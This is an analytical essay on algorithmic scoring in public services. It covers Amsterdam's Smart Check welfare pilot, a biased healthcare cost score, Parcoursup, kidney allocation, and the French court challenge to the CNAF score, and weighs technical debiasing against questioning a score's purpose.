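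For a few months in the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction:

| | More wrong flags by nationality | More wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men |
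| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. In internal tests it had been 20% more accurate.

The model gave too many ordinary applicants a high score partly because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, because there were so few applications in each group. Staff also decided which flags were wrong, so a change in how they judged different groups would have looked like a change in the model.

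In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to refine it. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

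One failed pilot doesn't show that debiasing never lasts. A better threshold and more representative training data might have improved the result, and de Koning's request for more time was reasonable. But Amsterdam had already done most of what advocates of responsible AI recommend, and its tests did little to predict what would happen with real applicants. A fairness metric calculated before launch therefore shouldn't be accepted as proof that a score is fair.

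Publishing information about the model didn't fully solve this problem either. *Researchworthiness* is the entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website that lists public bodies' algorithms. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025 and marked the model as out of use. But it still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and picks out applications better than staff do.

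Outside scrutiny was much more useful, although it required the city's cooperation. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results. Even so, auditors could use this arrangement to examine other welfare scores without seeing anyone's file.

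### Returning decisions to officials

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that he found this difficult because ending the pilot was a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?"

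Neither of them was responding to Guillaud, and the objections to his position come from this wider debate about scoring, not from reviews of his book. But they raise a serious objection to any argument for abandoning scores, and the Amsterdam case strengthens it. The city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. After the pilot, it promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but with the model gone it was under less pressure to examine that bias, and it postponed the report several times.

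Like Green, some people in Amsterdam rejected the choice between a score and the status quo. The Participation Council, a committee of benefits recipients and advocates that advised the city, had opposed Smart Check from the start. In March 2022 it called the experiment disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the committee, agreed that the existing process also discriminated and added that the committee had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for documents and officials' distrust of claimants. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people.

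An older Amsterdam policy shows why comparing error rates isn't enough. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which satisfied both demographic parity and equal error rates, yet few people would call it an improvement. Defenders of scoring can also cite the old policy. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city had wanted to check only the people who really needed checking, and a score that did this well would spare thousands of households a visit.

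Another common proposal is to keep the score and put an official in charge of the final decision. Guillaud (2026) scorns this idea in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*. He retells a story by the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on the waiting list for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. Staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the list without considering anyone's circumstances. Humans were involved at the end of the process, but they could only follow the procedure.

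Amsterdam tried to avoid this by having one employee check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigate it, and a third make the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. These safeguards may have prevented some bad decisions, but investigations still went up. Aloisi's story also gives reason to doubt that abolishing a score will bring back human judgement. If officials keep the same rules and targets, they may treat people much as they did when they had the score.

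### Predicting cost or illness

Most of the scores discussed so far were built to find people to investigate. A case from American healthcare is a harder test of Guillaud's argument because the institution wanted to help the people with the highest scores. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for additional care. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author, also helped write the best-known defence of algorithms as a way to detect discrimination.

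The score used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. If one of two equally sick patients cost $10,000 last year and the other $7,000, a program trained to predict spending will rank the second patient lower, and that ranking may be accurate as a prediction of spending. As Ragnedda and Ruiu put it, the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

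According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for additional care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is a calculation of who would have been selected, not a count of patients who received more care. The difference is still large, and it would come from a technical change to a score whose purpose stayed the same.

That refutes the strongest reading of Guillaud, which is that changing the calculation can never do much about injustice. The health systems could treat Black patients much more fairly by predicting something closer to what they cared about, without abandoning scoring or adopting a new purpose.

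The study also shows that fairness metrics alone can miss bias. An auditor who checked the score only against actual costs could have found that it worked equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers had to compare the score with patients' health to see the problem, which meant asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. Guillaud, like Ragnedda and Ruiu, wants auditors to ask this question, among others.

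The correction also worked only because being selected was good for patients. If an insurer used the same score to decide whose cover to cancel, switching the target variable from cost to illness would raise the share of Black patients among those losing their cover from 17.7% to 46.5%. The new target variable would measure sickness just as accurately, but the result would be appalling. The study therefore supports Guillaud's claim that purpose matters, but it also shows that he would be wrong to treat the choice of target variable as a technicality.

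The Amsterdam case raises the same issue. Smart Check's designers spent years trying to distribute wrongful investigations fairly, and de Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Guillaud had asked much the same question about France in 2021. Such an algorithm would be far less threatening to the people it selected, but it would still need debiasing. If the city trained it on past claimants, it would learn least about the groups who had seldom applied, and they might be the people who most need to be contacted.

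## The policies Guillaud draws from the argument

Guillaud's most concrete policy proposal is to find people who have never claimed the benefits they are owed. His other proposals are scattered through interviews and articles, and most are closer to principles than to draft laws. One comes from the headline of a review his site published in April 2025, which means "It is time to bring people's voices into the code". The review covered *Voices in the Code*, a book by the American researcher David Robinson. The table lists each proposal with the step of Guillaud's argument that seems to support it and what a believer in technical correction would probably do instead.

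| Guillaud's proposal | Where he makes it | Step it rests on | The technical alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build systems that help people claim benefits | Berthier's interview, 2021 | The institution chooses the purpose | Keep the inspections but spread the mistaken ones evenly |
| Let society decide where not to use computing at all | The same interview | Correction leaves the purpose intact | Test each system and withdraw those that fail |
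| Reform school placement and not just its formula | The same interview | Scoring sorts people into the deserving and the undeserving | Measure pupils' levels more accurately |
| Audit a score's purpose and proportionality | Souveraine Tech interview, 2022 | The institution chooses the purpose | Audit the differences between groups |
| Bring people's voices into the code | Review of Robinson, 2025 | The institution chooses the purpose | Let specialists choose the fairness metric |
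| Require interpretable models where they perform as well as opaque ones | Article on interpretability, 2026 | None directly | Much the same |

A government could adopt the last proposal without accepting any of Guillaud's argument. It could also adopt the first while keeping its inspections, as CNAF does when it runs campaigns about unclaimed benefits. The main disagreement is over the second, because it allows a society to reject a score that works well and treats every group alike. The principle doesn't determine which scores to reject.

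### University admissions

Parcoursup is the national platform that allocates places in French higher education. Courses rank their applicants, often starting with a calculation based on school marks. Guillaud complains that officials refine the formula for school placement when they should be reforming the policy, and this complaint applies quite well to Parcoursup.

The committee that oversees the platform's ethics has mostly recommended refinements. CESP (2023) thought Parcoursup had improved greatly but still lacked the public's full trust. It wanted courses to make their ranking criteria more transparent, partly by quantifying them more. A year later, according to News Tank's *Parcoursup Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement* (2024), the proposals included banks of standardised tests to make teachers' marking more consistent across schools, and help for the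 staff who rank applicants so that they could explain their methods without risk.

These are sensible repairs, but they can't make very fine rankings meaningful. Suppose each applicant's average, out of 20, carries a random marking error with a standard deviation of half a point, and one applicant is 0.1 points ahead of another. The error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 points. Without other information, the lower-ranked applicant has a 44% chance of being the stronger one. If standardised tests halve the marking error, the chance falls only to 39%.

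That is a good reason to group applicants into broad bands, or to draw lots between those who are nearly equal. The idea follows from the arithmetic, but Guillaud doesn't go that far in his remarks to Berthier. It also wouldn't create any places, so a course with 5,000 applicants for 100 places would still turn away 4,900.

Parcoursup's quota for grant holders also complicates Guillaud's contrast between politics and formulas. La Vie des idées (2021) explains that courses may not adjust their algorithm according to an applicant's school. This stops them from rewarding a prestigious school, but also from favouring applicants from schools in deprived areas. However, the law sets a minimum percentage of offers for pupils on means-tested grants, whatever their rank. If a course with 100 places has a 10% quota and only four grant holders in its top 100, six more will get offers ahead of applicants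 who ranked above them.

In effect, this gives grant holders a lower threshold, the kind of debiasing that is hardest to defend in public. France accepts lower thresholds based on income but not on ethnic origin. Parliament made a political choice and carried it out by changing how the rankings are used, so a political reform can sometimes consist of changing a formula.

### Boston's ambulances

Guillaud is more enthusiastic about a case that didn't require a better formula. His review of Ben Green's handbook describes Green's work with Boston's emergency medical service, which wanted its ambulances to arrive faster. Green looked at the records first, whereas an engineer might have tried to predict where the next calls would come from and position the ambulances accordingly. In Guillaud's account, most trips were not necessarily for people who needed emergency medical care. Many callers needed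 social services, which ambulance crews were providing without being equipped to do so.

Calls involving homelessness, drug use or mental illness were concentrated in certain neighbourhoods and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. Green and the emergency service proposed a separate community assistance team to handle these calls. The team gave these callers better care and left more ambulances free for medical emergencies.

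A hypothetical example shows why this could work better than a dispatch algorithm. If a city has 20 ambulances and 16 are out at any given time, an algorithm can only rearrange the remaining four. If a new team takes over a quarter of the work, 12 ambulances are out and eight are free. Even with the old dispatch rules, the next person to have a heart attack is more likely to have an ambulance nearby.

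Green says he now studies a service's problems before he analyses its data, and chooses an analysis because it is useful, even if it is simple. He also learned that a data scientist working alone achieves little. Guillaud draws the harsher conclusion that calculations are most often faulty.

The Boston case doesn't quite support that. Counting calls by place and hour was a calculation, and the city used it to decide where and when to send the new team. The case is also limited evidence about scoring, because nobody ranked individuals. It does show that the same data can serve very different purposes. A city that wanted to save money could have used the same counts to justify sending fewer ambulances to those neighbourhoods.

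### Kidneys and the question of a shared purpose

Some institutions can't avoid ranking people. There are far fewer donor kidneys than patients who need one, so someone has to decide who comes first. Robinson's book is about how the United States does this, and Le Clainche-Piel (2024) gives a critical account of it in *Aux algorithmes, citoyens !*.

Robinson read 1,500 pages of documents and interviewed about ten people involved in transplants and their regulation. Congress had said that organs should go to patients according to medical criteria. But doctors could still choose the patient least likely to reject the kidney, the one who would gain the most years of life, or the one who had waited longest, and medical knowledge isn't enough to decide which of these matters most. Robinson thinks programmers are badly placed to carry the moral burden of such choices.

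Health officials, doctors and patients' associations argued over the formula, using forecasts of what different versions would do. One dispute was over whether to give the best kidneys to the patients with the longest life expectancy, which would produce more years of life but push older patients down the list. They settled on directing the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of patients with the longest life expectancy.

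Another dispute was about biological compatibility. A close match makes rejection less likely, but a formula that gives it a lot of weight can reduce minority patients' access to transplants. A much simplified formula might give one point for each year of waiting and a bonus for a close match. Suppose one patient has waited five years without a close match, and another has waited three years and has one. A three-point bonus puts the second patient ahead by six points to five, while a one-point bonus puts the first ahead by five to four. The designers of the real formula adjusted its compatibility points several times to balance medical benefit against fairness. Later audits found that Black and Hispanic patients' access had improved relative to white patients'. Other rules also changed, so the adjustment may explain only part of the improvement.

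A shared purpose isn't enough to make a score just. The kidney formula has a big advantage over a benefits score, because everyone in the debate wanted patients to get transplants and nobody hoped to recover money from them. But they still had to bargain over whether the years a young patient might gain should count for more than the years an old patient had waited. Robinson asks only that the result be "mutually tolerable", which is a lower standard than justice.

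The bargaining was also less democratic than it sounds. Le Clainche-Piel points out that only a few representatives recognised by the institutions took part. Robinson, who went on to work for Apple, didn't observe how programmers turned the agreed rules into software, or whether doctors followed the results or worked around them. He concedes that focusing on the ethics of the formula draws attention away from the shortage that makes it necessary.

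The kidney case therefore gives some support to both sides. Guillaud can say that the formula improved because the people it affected could argue about its aims. A defender of correction can reply that much of the improvement came from auditing the results and changing the points. Both are probably right, and the corrections would have been hard to get without the argument about aims, since somebody had to object that favoring compatibility meant fewer transplants for minority patients.

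A benefits office could try something similar, but claimants would need the power to change what the score is for and to refuse inspections based on it. Amsterdam consulted benefits recipients about Smart Check, then went ahead with its pilot despite their opposition. That kind of consultation might improve the details of a score, but it can't give the office and claimants a shared purpose for it.

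### The court case against the CNAF score

French claimants' groups have gone to court to get rid of the CNAF score altogether. In July 2024, 15 organisations asked CNAF's director to revoke the decision to score claimants. The director didn't answer, and under French law two months of silence counted as a refusal. In October they asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that refusal. One of the 15 was Changer de Cap, the association whose findings on suspended benefits Guillaud had cited in 2022.

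In La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance*, the organisations first argue that CNAF processes a disproportionate amount of personal data. CNAF tested 4,360 variables for each claimant when it built its 2018 model and kept 41. The organisations next argue that the score breaches the EU's restrictions on automated decisions about individuals, and then that it discriminates indirectly, in a way inherent in the system. They ask the court to consider direct discrimination through particular variables only if these arguments fail.

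An engineer could answer the last argument by deleting the variables. The earlier arguments are much closer to Guillaud's position, because they would still apply after a good deal of debiasing. They may also be harder to win. CNAF can reply that the score doesn't decide anything automatically, since inspectors can depart from the ranked list, and that some checking is necessary to pay benefits correctly.

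Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, bringing the total to 25. ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) lists the newcomers:

- the union bodies CGT, Solidaires and a branch of the FSU
- Data for Good, Mouvement des mères isolées (a movement of lone mothers) and Féministes contre le cyberharcèlement (feminists against online harassment)
- European Digital Rights, AlgorithmWatch, the Panoptykon Foundation and ENAR itself, the European Network Against Racism

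The coalition wants the score banned, and it wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, France's official ombudsperson, sent the Conseil d'État an opinion which, according to the coalition, confirmed that the score was seriously discriminatory. In December the coalition added an internal CNAF study from 2025 in which it says CNAF acknowledged discriminatory effects. Both descriptions come from the claimants, who have an interest in the case, but an admission by CNAF itself would be strong evidence.

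CNAF had refused to release the code of the model in use, and the original application asked the court to treat discrimination as established until CNAF released it. On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of its current model. The new model no longer uses sex, nationality or address, which should also help CNAF against the claim of direct discrimination. This change does less to answer the complaints about the quantity of data and the concentration of inspections on poorer households. The coalition welcomed the publication but said that transparency was not enough, much as Guillaud had told Berthier in 2021.

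The case was still undecided when the new organisations joined. The court had said the written phase would close at the end of January, and the coalition expected a public hearing in the spring.

Winning a ban on the score would have a limited effect. CNAF began more than half of its in-person inspections in 2024 without using the score, and after a ban it could still pursue the same purpose by other means. The national health insurer and the pension fund also use risk scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Fight against algorithmic social control*.

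### European and Swiss rules

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some social scoring. It prohibits AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

The ban is closer to Guillaud's approach than to a fairness metric, since a company can't make a prohibited system lawful by treating every group equally. But it is much narrower than his argument. A benefits office that uses benefits records to check benefits mostly stays within one context, so an opponent would probably have to show that the inspections were unjustified or disproportionate. The case against CNAF relies on data protection and discrimination law instead.

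Switzerland has a more detailed set of proposals, though not yet a law. TA-SWISS, a Swiss body that assesses new technologies, found that public authorities already use forms of social scoring without clear political guidelines. ICTjournal's *TA-SWISS préconise d'encadrer le scoring social en Suisse* (2026) reports that TA-SWISS recommends democratic debate before any significant system is introduced and a clear legal basis for using it. TA-SWISS also recommends prohibiting all-encompassing scores and letting people refuse, without disadvantage, schemes that reward good behaviour.

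TA-SWISS also wants people to be able to find out what data an authority uses about them, why and by what logic, and to contest or correct the result. It would extend safeguards to decisions that an official approves only as a formality, a problem with human control that Guillaud has written about. Anyone who defends correcting biased systems could support other recommendations, such as requiring suppliers to allow audits and guard against structural discrimination, and monitoring systems after launch.

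One of the Swiss examples shows why an algorithm with a helpful purpose may still need debate. ETH Zurich and Stanford University developed it to estimate where an asylum seeker is most likely to find work, and the Swiss migration authority has tested it. It combines details such as language, origin, age, skills and gender with past results from the 26 cantons. Helping people find jobs is a kinder aim than looking for overpayments, but the algorithm could steer people away from places where employers have discriminated against others like them. An asylum seeker might also reasonably prefer living near a sister to living in the canton with the best job prospects.
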